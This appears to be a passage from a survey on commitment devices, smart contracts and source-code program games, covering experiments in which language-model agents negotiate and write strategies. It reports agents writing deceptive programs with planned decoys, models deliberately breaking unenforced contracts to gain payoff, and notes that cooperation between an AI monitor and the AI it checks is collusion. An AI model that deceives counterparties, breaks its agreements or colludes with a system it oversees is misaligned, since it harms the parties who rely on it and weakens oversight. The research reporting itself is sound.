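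Partial information can still support cooperation if it is related to what the programs do. Duclaux and colleagues adapted DupocBot to this setting. The original cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. The new version runs its proof search on every program the opponent might be, and cooperates if the programs that pass are likely enough in total. Unlike the original, it can be wrong about its opponent and cooperate with a defector. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that was possible in equilibrium and the amount that emerged when successful programs spread through a population. They regard this partly as a warning, because when one AI system is supposed to check another, cooperation between them is collusion, and a designer may want them to know less about each other.

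### Second accounts and side deals

A contract binds accounts, and one person can have several. A shop that has put down a deposit and promised not to sell below $500 could sell at $450 through another account. Identity checks would help, but Sun and colleagues consider them impractical for AI agents, which can acquire new identities more easily than people can. Where possible, it is safer for the contract to take custody of whatever the player would need to defect. For example, if the shop hands over its whole stock, it can't sell any of it through another account.

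Outsiders can also pay a player to defect. If an outsider offers Rose a bribe of *b*, she gets 3 − *d* + *b* by defecting against a cooperator, which is more than the 2 she gets by cooperating if *b* is above *d* − 1. With a deposit of 1.5, a bribe of just over 0.5 is enough. The deposit therefore has to exceed 1 plus the largest bribe anyone would offer. When the players are shops that have agreed to keep prices high, their customers have a reason to offer a bribe. The customers could put it in their own smart contract, so Rose would not have to trust them to pay.

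Landis and Schwartzbach define a *side contract* as a contract that a player deploys to act for them in another game. A game is side contract resilient if its equilibrium stays the same when every player can deploy one. They examined two published contracts for online sales that do mostly the same thing and found that only one was resilient. In the other, a seller could use a side contract to force a buyer who had received the goods to reject the delivery, and the buyer then lost a deposit. Checking for resilience is easy in two-player games where players move in turn and see every earlier move, but in general it is computationally intractable.

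The blockchain itself may not be resilient. Users normally bid for space in the next block of transactions. Landis and Schwartzbach showed that, if the bidders' valuations are not too far apart, one user can deploy a contract that secures a place for almost nothing and makes the others enter a lottery for the remaining places. This benefits the users at the miners' expense.

Players can also use side contracts against each other. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) proves that giving one player a smart contract is equivalent to letting that player commit to a strategy first. For instance, Rose could commit to signing the escrow only if Bill pays her part of his gain.

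Anyone who runs part of the mechanism can also be bribed. In Sun and colleagues' traffic example, a driver who follows the signals gets an average payoff of 4.33. This rises to 7 if the driver bribes whoever controls the signal to show "go fast" every time, and nobody can detect the fraud from a single signal because it might have come up by chance. Similarly, agents that want to keep their parameters private may ask an intermediary to certify what they are running, and the intermediary can be bribed to lie.

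### Keeping players in until the end

The escrow must let a player withdraw before the other has signed, and must prevent it afterwards. A smart contract can easily enforce this, but a locked deposit only penalizes defection, and the penalty may turn out to be too small. If the deposit is in ether and ether loses half its value, a deposit worth 1.5 falls to 0.75, and both players will defect. The same happens if the gain from defecting rises above *d* while the money is locked. Sun and colleagues warn that penalties work poorly when payoffs are occasionally huge, and mention an April 2023 incident in which somebody exploited such a mismatch and caused a $20 million loss.

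The order of moves can also matter, because whoever assembles the next block can see pending transactions and insert their own before or after them. This doesn't affect the escrow, where cooperation is dominant even for a player who knows what the other has done. But it would let a player rig the lottery that Kalai and colleagues use to decide who fights and who relinquishes. Each player contributes a number, and one who saw the other's number first could choose the winner.

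The players can prevent this by keeping their numbers hidden until both have submitted one, as in the custody example. A deposit can then deter a player who is about to lose from refusing to reveal their number. If both players would fight after a refusal, the losing player would get 2 by refusing instead of 0, so a deposit above 2 would be enough.

### Contracts for AI agents

Sun and colleagues, many of whom worked for blockchain organisations, argued in 2023 that cooperative AI researchers took commitment for granted. They ran no experiments, but called for tests of AI agents on real blockchains, where the agents would handle real money and face attackers. Several proposals and experiments have since let agents sign contracts, though mostly in simulated games.

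*The Agent Economy* (2026) starts from the problem that nobody can sue an AI agent. It proposes that an agent hiring another for a computation should lock the payment in a smart contract, which releases the money when it receives a cryptographic proof that the work is complete. This arrangement works only for results that a computer can check.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) tries to prevent breaches instead of punishing them. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through a fixed set of tools. Before each use of a tool, the agent must supply a formal proof that the action will keep to the contract, whatever happens in response. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

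In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract caps spending at €2,000, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the passport go only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and a €300 fee. When the agency's agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency commission, it can't produce a valid proof, so no booking takes place. When a fraudulent email persuades it to send the passport to a stranger, it again can't produce a valid proof, so the passport isn't sent. Once the agency's agent proves it has the bookings and the visa, the Airlock releases the fee without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

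This design addresses all four assumptions, so neither side has to read or trust the agent. The tools record what the agent does, and remote attestation shows both sides which software the Airlock is running. The agent has no other route to the passport, and it can't cancel the contract.

The parties do have to trust each tool's description. If a booking service charges more than its description allows, a valid proof won't protect the budget. A fixed AI model rates the hotels, and a cleverly written listing might cause it to give a wrong rating. The contract may also fail to express what the parties wanted, for example by requiring a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match. Ciliberto and colleagues proved their guarantees and checked them in Lean, but they have not measured how often agents can find the proofs in time. Their construction also covers only one agent under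 one contract, so it doesn't yet let two agents make their actions depend on each other.

Experiments with simpler contracts give some idea of how agents would use them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language models play four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Before each game, every player proposed a contract specifying payments between the players for particular actions. The players voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect only if they then accepted it. On a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (full cooperation), the models averaged 0.07 without contracts and 0.80 with them. Every action was observed perfectly and every payment was automatic, so these results show what agents do when enforcement presents no difficulty.

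*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts in code with contracts in ordinary language. Two copies of a model crossed a board of red and blue squares, and each had to pay for its moves with chips of the matching colour. They could promise to pay for each other's moves, but without a contract, players failed to keep 32% of these promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% to 94% across models.

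With a coded contract, the transfers happened automatically, and a player who didn't have the chips they owed scored zero. With a contract in ordinary language, another model reread the negotiation at every turn and decided whether the contract covered the move. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both players reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a coded one and 46% with one in ordinary language. The contracts in ordinary language covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but players who had them made fewer additional trades. When they refused a trade, they usually said that the contract already gave them what they needed. Most of the models played each board only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

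Agents also break contracts they could keep. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models negotiated agreements such as a catering contract. When chance played a large part in the outcome, only three of nine pairs of models agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not stop the models from defecting.

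## Conditional programs written by language models

People designed CliqueBot, FairBot and the other programs that read an opponent's source code. A language model acting on somebody's behalf would often have to write its own conditional rule. It would need to write one that works and that others will accept, and judge correctly what another party's rule will do. If nothing enforces the rule, the model would also have to keep to it.

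### Models that submit programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models play games by submitting Python programs. In one game, two programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each received the other's source code and the history of play. After each match, both agents saw the program they had faced and could replace their own. Each pairing of agents played ten runs of ten matches. All the agents used the same model, Kimi K2, which wrote a plan in words and then turned it into code.

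The other game was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move at the same time on a small grid that always holds one red and one blue coin. A player who collects a coin gets 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Cooperating means taking only coins of one's own colour.

All the agents were instructed to maximize their score. Payoff-maximizing agents had no other goal. Cooperative agents also had to avoid deceiving or harming their opponents, while deceptive agents could mislead opponents when it helped, including through how their code looked.

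Another model, GPT-4o, classified how each new program responded to the opponent's previous one. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation, and occasionally copied their opponent's logic. Deceptive agents most often tried to exploit a weakness, and only they regularly wrote programs meant to mislead. Payoff-maximizing agents mixed attack and defence. Only about 10% of programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. These results depend on one model's judgement, and GPT-4o also had access to the agents' written plans, which may have made deception easier to spot.

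Deception gained little. Agents of every type generally scored best against cooperative ones, but the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents.

The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. By then the models had seen how their opponent wrote and played, so they responded to its last program instead of writing one that would read its next. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their code became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat. Much of the cooperation therefore probably came from reciprocity over ten rounds, which doesn't require seeing code. Tit for tat has nothing to respond to in a single round, and these matches don't show whether a model would come up with something like FairBot.

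Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen in a population where agents that score above average become more common. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximizing agents take over from any starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents is stable, but so is a population of deceptive ones, so the result depends on the starting mix. These labels describe the agents' instructions, so a deceptive agent could still submit a program that cooperates.

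### A deceptive program

One deceptive agent in the Coin Game noticed that its opponent followed a fixed rule for choosing which coin to chase. It wrote a program that looked one step ahead. In outline:

```
for each move I could make:
    predict which coin the opponent will head for
    move the opponent one step towards it
    score = 1 if I take my coin, 2 if I take the opponent's
    subtract the opponent's score, counted the same way
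play the move with the highest score
```

Suppose the agent is the blue player, in the top left corner of a three-by-three board whose edges wrap around. The blue coin is directly below it and the red coin is directly to its right. The red player is in the bottom right corner, two steps from either coin. Moving up or left takes no coin and scores 0, moving down takes the blue coin and scores 1, and moving right takes the red coin and scores 2. The program therefore moves right.

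The blue player gets 1 point for either coin, but taking the red one also lowers the opponent's score by 2. The agent's instructions were to maximize its own score, but it wrote a program that maximizes its lead.

The program also gives the simulated opponent the two coins in the wrong order, so it predicts that the red player will chase blue coins first, although the agent had noted that player's preference for red ones in its plan.

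The finished program also lacks the planned deception, which was a decoy function and a comment describing the code as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The instructions for writing the code had forbidden comments. Anyone who reads the program can see that it simulates the opponent.

### Replying to code with code

Lin and colleagues, who proposed that players write their strategies as source code, also tried training such programs against each other. One player's program stays fixed while a language model, o4-mini, reads it and writes a program in response. The system runs the new program and turns any error messages and the game's results into written feedback, which it uses to revise the model's instructions for the next attempt. After several attempts, the players swap roles. At the end, the system keeps the pair of programs with the highest total payoff.

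They tested this on three games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In the hardest of them, the Climbing Game, each player receives:

| | Other plays 0 | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player plays 0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Player plays 1 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Player plays 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

(The rows are the first player's actions and the columns the second's.) Without type declarations and comments, the first player's final program was:

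```
policy_0(game_history):
    return [1.0, 0.0, 0.0]
```

The three numbers are the probabilities of playing 0, 1 and 2. The second player's program returned the same numbers, so both played 0 and received 11, the highest payoff in the game. The first program also contained the comment "I am matching your cooperation. Please keep playing 0." The comment has no effect when the program runs, but the model writing the other player's program can read it.

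This program is unconditional because it would play 0 against any opponent, including one that had switched to 1, which would lose both players 30. The model uses the opponent's code when writing the program, but the program itself does not use that code when it runs. This is enough to sustain cooperation in the Climbing Game, where neither player can gain by moving away from the payoff of 11, but it would not be enough in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best reply is always to defect.

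The method found the best outcome in all three games. It was less reliable in a foraging task on a five-by-five grid, where two players had to stand next to the same food and load it together. The average result fluctuated and worsened in the later stages, and Lin and colleagues kept the programs from the sixteenth step. They did not compare their method with any other, or with players that couldn't see each other's code, so their results don't show that reading code helped.

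### Judging another's program

Programs used to have serious difficulty analysing an opponent's code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), such analysis was so fragile in a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament that the top programs ignored their opponents' code. A later tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead.

Language models are much better at judging from a program's code whether it will cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Replacing almost every name in the code with a meaningless string lowered this only to 84%, so the model wasn't just recognising names like "tit for tat". Some weaker models were right less than half the time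 when they had to answer at once, but improved when they could reason first. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40% to 80%. The models found strategies that randomise harder to judge.

A 12% error rate is high for a player about to rely on the answer. The question also involved only the simplest possible opponent, so it did not test whether a model can predict how a program will respond to another program's code. Duclaux and colleagues addressed that harder question by proving the outcome of every pairing among eight short programs. The proofs were checked by computer, and some were written by hand and others by an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude models.

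A less demanding approach is to cooperate with programs that look similar. In another experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, two copies of DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs meant to do this, without seeing each other's work. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After both cooperated in a round, both cooperated in the next in 305 of 306 cases.

These programs cooperated even though their texts differed, which two CliqueBots could not have done. But the instructions had suggested crude checks that a deceptive program could easily fool, such as counting the words "cooperate" and "defect" in the opponent's code. The instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat when the code was unclear, which may explain much of the cooperation. The programs faced only each other, so none had to detect a deceptive opponent.

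*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* uses no code. Players write their strategies in ordinary prose, and a language model determines what the strategies imply for each other. This method tolerates differences in wording, but the outcome depends on how the model interprets the strategies, as it did with the ordinary-language contracts that Wyse and colleagues tested.

### A similarity score in place of source code

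Before language models wrote such programs, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) showed that players may not need to see each other's code to cooperate. In its model, each player's program receives a single number, possibly with random error, that measures how much the two programs differ.

Suppose Rose and Bill play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. Each submits a threshold, and each player's program cooperates if the difference it receives is no larger than that player's threshold. This difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and both always cooperate.

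Rose might try to defect sometimes by lowering her threshold to 1 − *x*, where *x* is at most 1/2. This makes the gap *x*. Her program now cooperates with probability 1 − 2*x*, but Bill's also becomes less cooperative, with probability 1 − *x*. She gains 3 when he cooperates and loses 1 when she does, so her average payoff is

3(1 − *x*) − (1 − 2*x*) = 2 − *x*.

This is less than the 2 she gets by matching his threshold. If she lowers her threshold further, she never cooperates and only makes Bill cooperate less. Raising it also widens the gap, so she can't gain that way either. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to set a threshold of 1. It is also an equilibrium for both to set 0.5, in which case each cooperates half the time, or for both to set 0, in which case they always defect.

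Oesterheld and colleagues also proved a folk theorem showing that, with a suitable score, two players can reach the same range of outcomes that Tennenholtz found for programs that read each other's full source code.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator could supply the score, or that agents might be able to see that they come from the same code base. The score must also respond to any change that matters. If a player could defect more without affecting the score, cooperation would break down, as it does in Duclaux and colleagues' theorem on undetectable deviations.

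They then tested whether neural networks could learn to use a similarity score. To make this difficult, they replaced the two actions of the Prisoner's Dilemma with mathematical functions. A network's payoff depended on how close its own function was to one representing defection and how close its opponent's was to one representing cooperation. Full cooperation gave each network −1, and full defection gave each −5.

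When the networks started at random and took turns learning to respond to each other, they generally ended up defecting, and none of the 26 runs led to cooperation. Cooperating with similar opponents helps a network only if its opponent does the same, and a network that starts at random is unlikely to meet such an opponent. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. With this preparation, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully at the end of the preparation, but quickly became less cooperative when they trained against each other.

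### Proposing contracts that others accept

Tewolde and colleagues had six language models propose, vote on and sign contracts. They measured the quality of the proposals separately from their popularity, which matters because a good rule is of little use if nobody else agrees to it. Each combination of models played three times.

A contract counted as sound if its payments made cooperation weakly dominant. The models' proposals were sound 94% of the time in a public goods game and 81% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They did worse in a trust game where the two players have different roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5's proposals were sound 83% of the time in that game, but the other models' rates were only 50% to 67%.

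In most of the games, at least one proposal won approval from every player 70% to 90% of the time. The players then accepted the winning contract even more often. Since a group needs only one good proposal, a model that writes poor contracts can still benefit from the others' proposals.

Tewolde and colleagues also had the models design *mediators*, which are closer to the programs of a commitment game. A mediator is a published rule that acts for every player who delegates to it, and its actions depend on who has delegated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate and defect for a player who delegates alone. In this game and the trust game, delegating was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators.

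The models were less consistent about using them. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the dominant strategy but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Mediators averaged 0.70 on the scale where 1 is full cooperation, compared with 0.80 for contracts. In a simulated population where higher-scoring models became more common, both averages rose to almost exactly 1.

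A model can also accept a contract with poor terms. With contracts, the average score was 1.14 for Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.45 for GPT-4o. Scores above 1 are possible because the contracts transfer payments between players.

These games have only a few actions and a table of known payoffs. The supplier contracts in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* lasted 11 weeks, and prices, spoilage and losses in delivery could vary. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts failed to benefit both sides. A simple program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them tended to reach better deals than the models did.

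The models also left out conditions. For instance, none of their contracts reduced the customer's payment if the delivery fell short. When the instructions encouraged such clauses, the models included them, but this did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil.

### Keeping a contract that nothing enforces

The same study tested whether the models would honour a contract without enforcement. The models played 4,860 games under 180 prepared contracts, with fixed programs as partners. One program kept to the contract until the other side broke it. Against this partner, the models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role.

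The highest breach rate was for GPT-5.6-Sol as a customer, which typically received all the goods and then withheld the last payment. It earned 366 on average, compared with 344 for a program that honoured the contract. In one game, Claude Opus 5, as the supplier, stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning found that 94% of customers' breaches were deliberate, compared with 56% of suppliers'.

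The models were told only to maximize their own payoff, and a customer who has received everything has nothing to gain by paying. Telling the models not to break the contract first, or that the parties would deal with each other again, reduced breaches to between 3% and 13%. It also reduced the models' earnings, so an owner who cares only about profit has a reason to leave such instructions out.

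## Reaching the cooperative equilibrium

Even a well-written and fully enforced commitment achieves nothing unless all the parties make it. Apart from refund bonuses, the devices described so far make cooperation an equilibrium but don't remove the equilibrium in which cooperation fails. Duclaux and colleagues prove that two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because neither responds to the other.

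Some of these failures are more plausible than others, depending on whether the failing choice is weakly dominated.

| Device | Failing equilibrium | Is the failing choice weakly dominated? |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance contract that needs everyone | Nobody pledges | Yes, by pledging |
| Assurance contract that needs only some of the group | Nobody pledges | No, because refusing is better if enough others pledge |
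| Two-party escrow | Neither player signs | Yes, by signing |
| Source comparison (CliqueBot) | Both programs always defect | Only if players choose from a short list of programs |
| Proof search (DupocBot) | Both programs always defect | No, because DupocBot gets 2 from an unconditional cooperator and a defector gets 3 |

If signing the escrow is free, a player who sees any chance that the other will sign should sign. But blockchains charge fees. If signing costs *c*, a player gets 2 − *c* when the other signs and −*c* when the other doesn't, so signing is worthwhile only if the chance that the other signs is above *c*/2. With a fee of 0.1, that is 5%. The fee turns the game into a *stag hunt*, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. It is now a strict equilibrium for neither player to sign, although players will end up there only if they think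 the other is very unlikely to sign.

If players can submit any program, there is no such argument against always defecting, because any other program might meet an opponent that defects only against it. An unconditional defector would get 3 against that opponent, while the other program would get at most 0. Limiting players to a short list of options can prevent this. In the divorce example of Kalai and colleagues, hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant partly because no available lawyer treats flexible lawyers worse than tough ones.

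### Well-meaning programs that defect on each other

Cooperation can also fail when both players submit programs designed to cooperate, as with two slightly different versions of CliqueBot. Cooper and colleagues point out that people in different communities might write such versions. Either player would have got 2 by submitting the other's program.

Oesterheld's 2022 note examines whether less brittle programs can cooperate with each other. It compares FairBot, PrudentBot, GroundedFairBot and CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". With one adjustment to PrudentBot, any two of these four cooperate with each other, but none cooperates with CliqueBot. If GroundedFairBot's chance *e* of cooperating outright is at most 2/3, each pair is also an equilibrium, because no program can get more than 2, the payoff from mutual cooperation, against any of the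 four.

It may seem surprising that a program that searches for proofs can cooperate with one that runs simulations. The reason is that GroundedFairBot either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so facing it is much like facing a copy of oneself. Against FairBot, the argument goes as follows:

1. If FairBot cooperates, GroundedFairBot cooperates too.
2. If there is a proof that GroundedFairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates.
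3. Therefore, if there is a proof that GroundedFairBot cooperates, it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, so both programs cooperate.

CIMCIC doesn't even need Löb's theorem here, because the statement it has to prove follows directly from GroundedFairBot's code.

PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that always defect against an unconditional defector. GroundedFairBot cooperates with such a defector with probability *e*, so PrudentBot defects against it. If *e* is 0.01, GroundedFairBot then cooperates with PrudentBot only 1% of the time. Oesterheld adjusts PrudentBot to require only that its opponent defect against an unconditional defector with probability at least *θ*. The two programs then cooperate if *θ* is at most 1 − *e*.

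These results assume that proofs can be any length. Duclaux and colleagues found that DupocBot and CIMCIC still cooperate when proof length is limited. PrudentBot cooperates with either of them only if it can prove within the limit that a search fails, and nobody knows whether it can.

Programs can also be incompatible because their designers disagree about how to treat third parties. The library of Duclaux and colleagues includes TitForTatBot, which simulates its opponent against an unconditional cooperator and copies the opponent's move. PrudentBot defects against unconditional cooperators, so TitForTatBot defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot therefore finds no proof that TitForTatBot will cooperate, and defects as well. A longer proof search would not help, because TitForTatBot does defect.

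### Which equilibrium a population reaches

Duclaux and colleagues also studied which programs would survive if players copied whatever was succeeding. They chose eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma: an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, DupocBot, CupodBot, TitForTatBot and three others that simulate their opponent against test programs. Of these three, OBot and EBot matter for the results. OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both the unconditional cooperator and the unconditional defector. EBot defects against any program that cooperates with the unconditional defector, but cooperates with most others.

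Players could randomise among the eight programs. The game has 21 *extreme* equilibria, which fall into three separate groups. All the other equilibria are mixtures of the extreme ones.

| | Extreme equilibria | Chance that both cooperate | Average payoff | Programs in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | 1 | 2 | DupocBot, alone or with the unconditional cooperator, TitForTatBot or both |
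| Partial cooperation | 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 | Unconditional cooperator (1/2), OBot (1/3), EBot (1/6) |
| Full defection | 4 | 0 | 0 | Unconditional defector, alone or with up to 1/3 OBot |

DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, with a probability of at least 1/9. Its presence removes the incentive to exploit programs that cooperate more readily. An unconditional defector gets 3 from an unconditional cooperator and 0 from DupocBot, so if two thirds of opponents are unconditional cooperators and the rest are DupocBots, the defector averages 2, the same as every other program. If the share of unconditional cooperators were any higher, the defector would average more than the others.

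Duclaux and colleagues used *replicator dynamics* to see which group a population would reach. In this model, programs meet at random, and a program's share grows whenever it scores above the population's average. They started 1,000 populations with randomly chosen shares of the eight programs, and all 1,000 reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, DupocBot, TitForTatBot and the unconditional cooperator all survived, because each scores 2 against any of the others once the defectors are gone.

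The result is less certain with other programs. With two "trolls" added to the original eight programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. One troll cooperates with everything except DupocBot, so an unconditional defector earns 3 against it and DupocBot earns 0. Adding CIMCIC and its mirror image brought the rate back to 100%. CIMCIC acts just like DupocBot against the original eight programs, but the troll doesn't recognise its code. The rate also depends on whether proofs that a search fails fit within the limit, which is an open question. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that they don't. If they do, 95.9% of populations of the original eight programs reach full cooperation.

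A few hand-picked programs can therefore shift the result, and the starting shares matter too. Because Duclaux and colleagues drew them evenly from all possible mixtures, DupocBot started with an eighth of the population on average. A real population might begin with almost all defectors. If DupocBot has a small share *x* and everyone else always defects, its average payoff is 2*x* while the defectors get 0. It will spread, but slowly, and a starting share ten times smaller takes about ten times as long to grow. Slow growth may be why 23 populations in the ten-program library were still defecting when the simulation stopped.

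The simulations also assign no payoff penalty to proof searches. If each search subtracted *c* from the searcher's payoff, DupocBot would average 2*x* − *c* among defectors and could spread only if its share were already above *c*/2. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020) reached a similar conclusion in a model of firms choosing which technology to adopt, where firms that arrange agreements beforehand do well only if the cost of arranging them is low enough compared with the benefit of coordinating.

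Replicator dynamics might describe companies that copy one another's successful software, but they are not very informative about two parties who deal with each other once, or two learners who keep adapting to each other. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* cites a 2020 study by Hutter of programs like GroundedFairBot, with only a few adjustable settings. When each player repeatedly switched to the best response to the other, they failed to reach the cooperative equilibria. This is probably because a learner whose only opponent defects gains nothing by becoming a conditional cooperator, whereas a rare conditional cooperator in a large population sometimes meets another one.

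Programs may also know only part of one another's code. Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. Suppose programs cooperate only if they are at least 80% sure that they are facing a suitable opponent. When the signal reflected how similarly programs behave, every simulated population reached full cooperation at a transparency of 48% or more, and none did below that. When it reflected how similar their code looks, the threshold was 57%. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level. (These thresholds also assume that the proofs about failed searches don't fit.)

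### Talking first and sharing standards

Two parties who deal only once can't wait for a population to evolve, but they can tell each other what they plan to do. Such statements are more credible before signing a contract than before an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. In the ordinary game, Rose gains if Bill believes her promise to cooperate, whether or not she intends to keep it, so he has reason to doubt her. If she instead says she will sign a particular contract, she has no reason to lie, because his signature has no effect unless she signs too.

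Without talking, the parties may sign different contracts, like the buyer and seller in the estate agent's office. If ten contracts suit them equally well and each party picks one at random, they match 10% of the time. If the contracts divide the gains differently, the parties also have to negotiate over which one to sign.

Even after talking, each party may be wrong about what the other will do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that research on program games has focused on equilibria rather than on failures to coordinate on one. Some theories of talk before play have a similar gap. Rabin's negotiated equilibrium, for example, assumes that each player knows the other's strategy, apart from any randomising. The 2024 paper instead lets players hold mistaken beliefs about which programs the others will submit.

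People who write programs at different times can coordinate through a published standard instead of talking. If the programs compare source code, the standard has to be an exact text, which makes it hard to update. When some users switch to a new version of CliqueBot, the old version defects against it because the text differs. If the new version makes an exception and cooperates with the old one, the user who upgraded gets −1. The new version should therefore defect against the old one too, and the two groups stop cooperating with each other until everyone has upgraded.

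A standard for the programs in Oesterheld's note can be much looser, because they don't need matching code. It would still have to specify some policies, such as whether a program may exploit unconditional cooperators and how certain PrudentBot must be that its opponent punishes defectors. Some variety in the code may even be useful, because a troll can single out a program that everybody copies. The troll in the ten-program library singles out DupocBot this way, but CIMCIC escaped it because its code was different.

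### A bonus for signing alone

The escrow's failing equilibrium also disappears if a player who signs alone receives a bonus *s*. This is a refund bonus for a group of two in which both have to take part. If both players sign, they cooperate and get 2 each. If the contract doesn't take effect, both defect as usual, and one player's payoffs are:

| | Other signs | Other does not sign |
|---|---|---|
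| Player signs | 2 | *s* |
| Player does not sign | 0 | 0 |

Without the bonus, the top right entry would be 0 and signing would be only weakly dominant. With any *s* above zero, signing is strictly dominant, so neither player has to guess what the other will do. If there is a fee of *c* for signing, the top row becomes 2 − *c* and *s* − *c*, so signing stays strictly dominant only if the bonus is larger than the fee.

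The bonus could come from an outsider, such as the platform that hosts the contract or a patron who wants the two players to cooperate. The contract can't take it from the player who refuses, because that player hasn't deposited anything, and if it came from the signer's own deposit, the signer would gain nothing. The outsider has to lock up only *s* in advance, because at most one player can sign alone. If both players understand the contract, both sign and the outsider gets the money back.

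Rose could also fund a bonus for Bill. She deposits *s*, which the contract pays to him if he signs and she doesn't. Signing is now strictly dominant for him. Rose can work out that he will sign, so she signs as well, because she gets 2 by signing and −*s* by refusing.

But if Bill can see Rose's deposit before he decides, she could sign the escrow first. He would then get 2 by signing and 0 by refusing, so he would sign without a bonus. A bonus is most useful when the players have to sign at the same time, or when neither wants to risk paying the fee for nothing.

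An outsider who funds bonuses risks being cheated if anyone can open several accounts. A person with two accounts could sign with one, refuse with the other and collect *s* without a real partner or game. Keeping the bonus only slightly above the fee leaves little to steal. Two genuine players have no reason to cheat this way unless *s* is above 4, their joint gain from cooperating.

A similar bonus for programs would have to be much larger. Suppose an outsider pays *s* to any player who submits the standard CliqueBot when the other player doesn't. The other player's program might cooperate with every program except CliqueBot. Against that program, an unconditional defector would get 3 and CliqueBot would get only *s*, so submitting CliqueBot is strictly dominant only if *s* is above 3.

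### Designing the commitment stage

Signing in turn works for the escrow because the second player can see what the first has done. Kalai and colleagues asked more broadly whether someone could design commitments that lead only to *efficient* outcomes, meaning that no other outcome is better for everyone. Two later papers tried to do this by having players commit in a set order, and reached opposite conclusions about large groups.

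*Sequential commitment games* (Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz, 2017) studies games in which players act in turn. A mediator knows when each player acts but not what they prefer. Before play begins, the mediator goes through the possible decisions in a fixed order and asks the player who would make each one whether they want to commit to an action. Commitments are voluntary, public and irreversible.

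If Rose moves first in the caps example, Bill can use this stage to commit to giving her his cap if she gives him hers, and they swap.

The mediator has to ask in the right order. In one of Arieli and colleagues' examples, the first player goes left or right, and the second player then picks one of two outcomes (the first player's payoff comes first):

| | Second player's options |
|---|---|
| First player goes left | 1, 4 or 3, 3 |
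| First player goes right | 0, 0 or 2, 2 |

If the mediator asks the first player to commit before the second, the first player goes right and each gets 2, although both would prefer 3. The first player avoids going left because the second player would then choose the outcome that gives them 4 and leaves the first with 1.

If the mediator instead asks the second player first, that player commits to the outcomes (1, 4) on the left and (0, 0) on the right. The first player then goes left. The result is lopsided but efficient, because no other outcome gives the second player as much. Arieli and colleagues proved that every two-player game has an order of asking that leads to an efficient outcome. The mediator works through the game branch by branch, asking about each decision only after all the decisions that could follow it. The proof assumes that if one player is indifferent between two outcomes,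 the other is too.

In one four-player game structure, every order of commitment leads to an inefficient outcome for some payoffs. Whether this can happen with three players remained open. The main example, with players Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan, shows how an irreversible commitment can backfire. Cara commits first, and can make one branch of the game worth either 3 or 1 to everyone. Dan can then commit to an action on the other branch that would give Cara −3 and everyone else 4.

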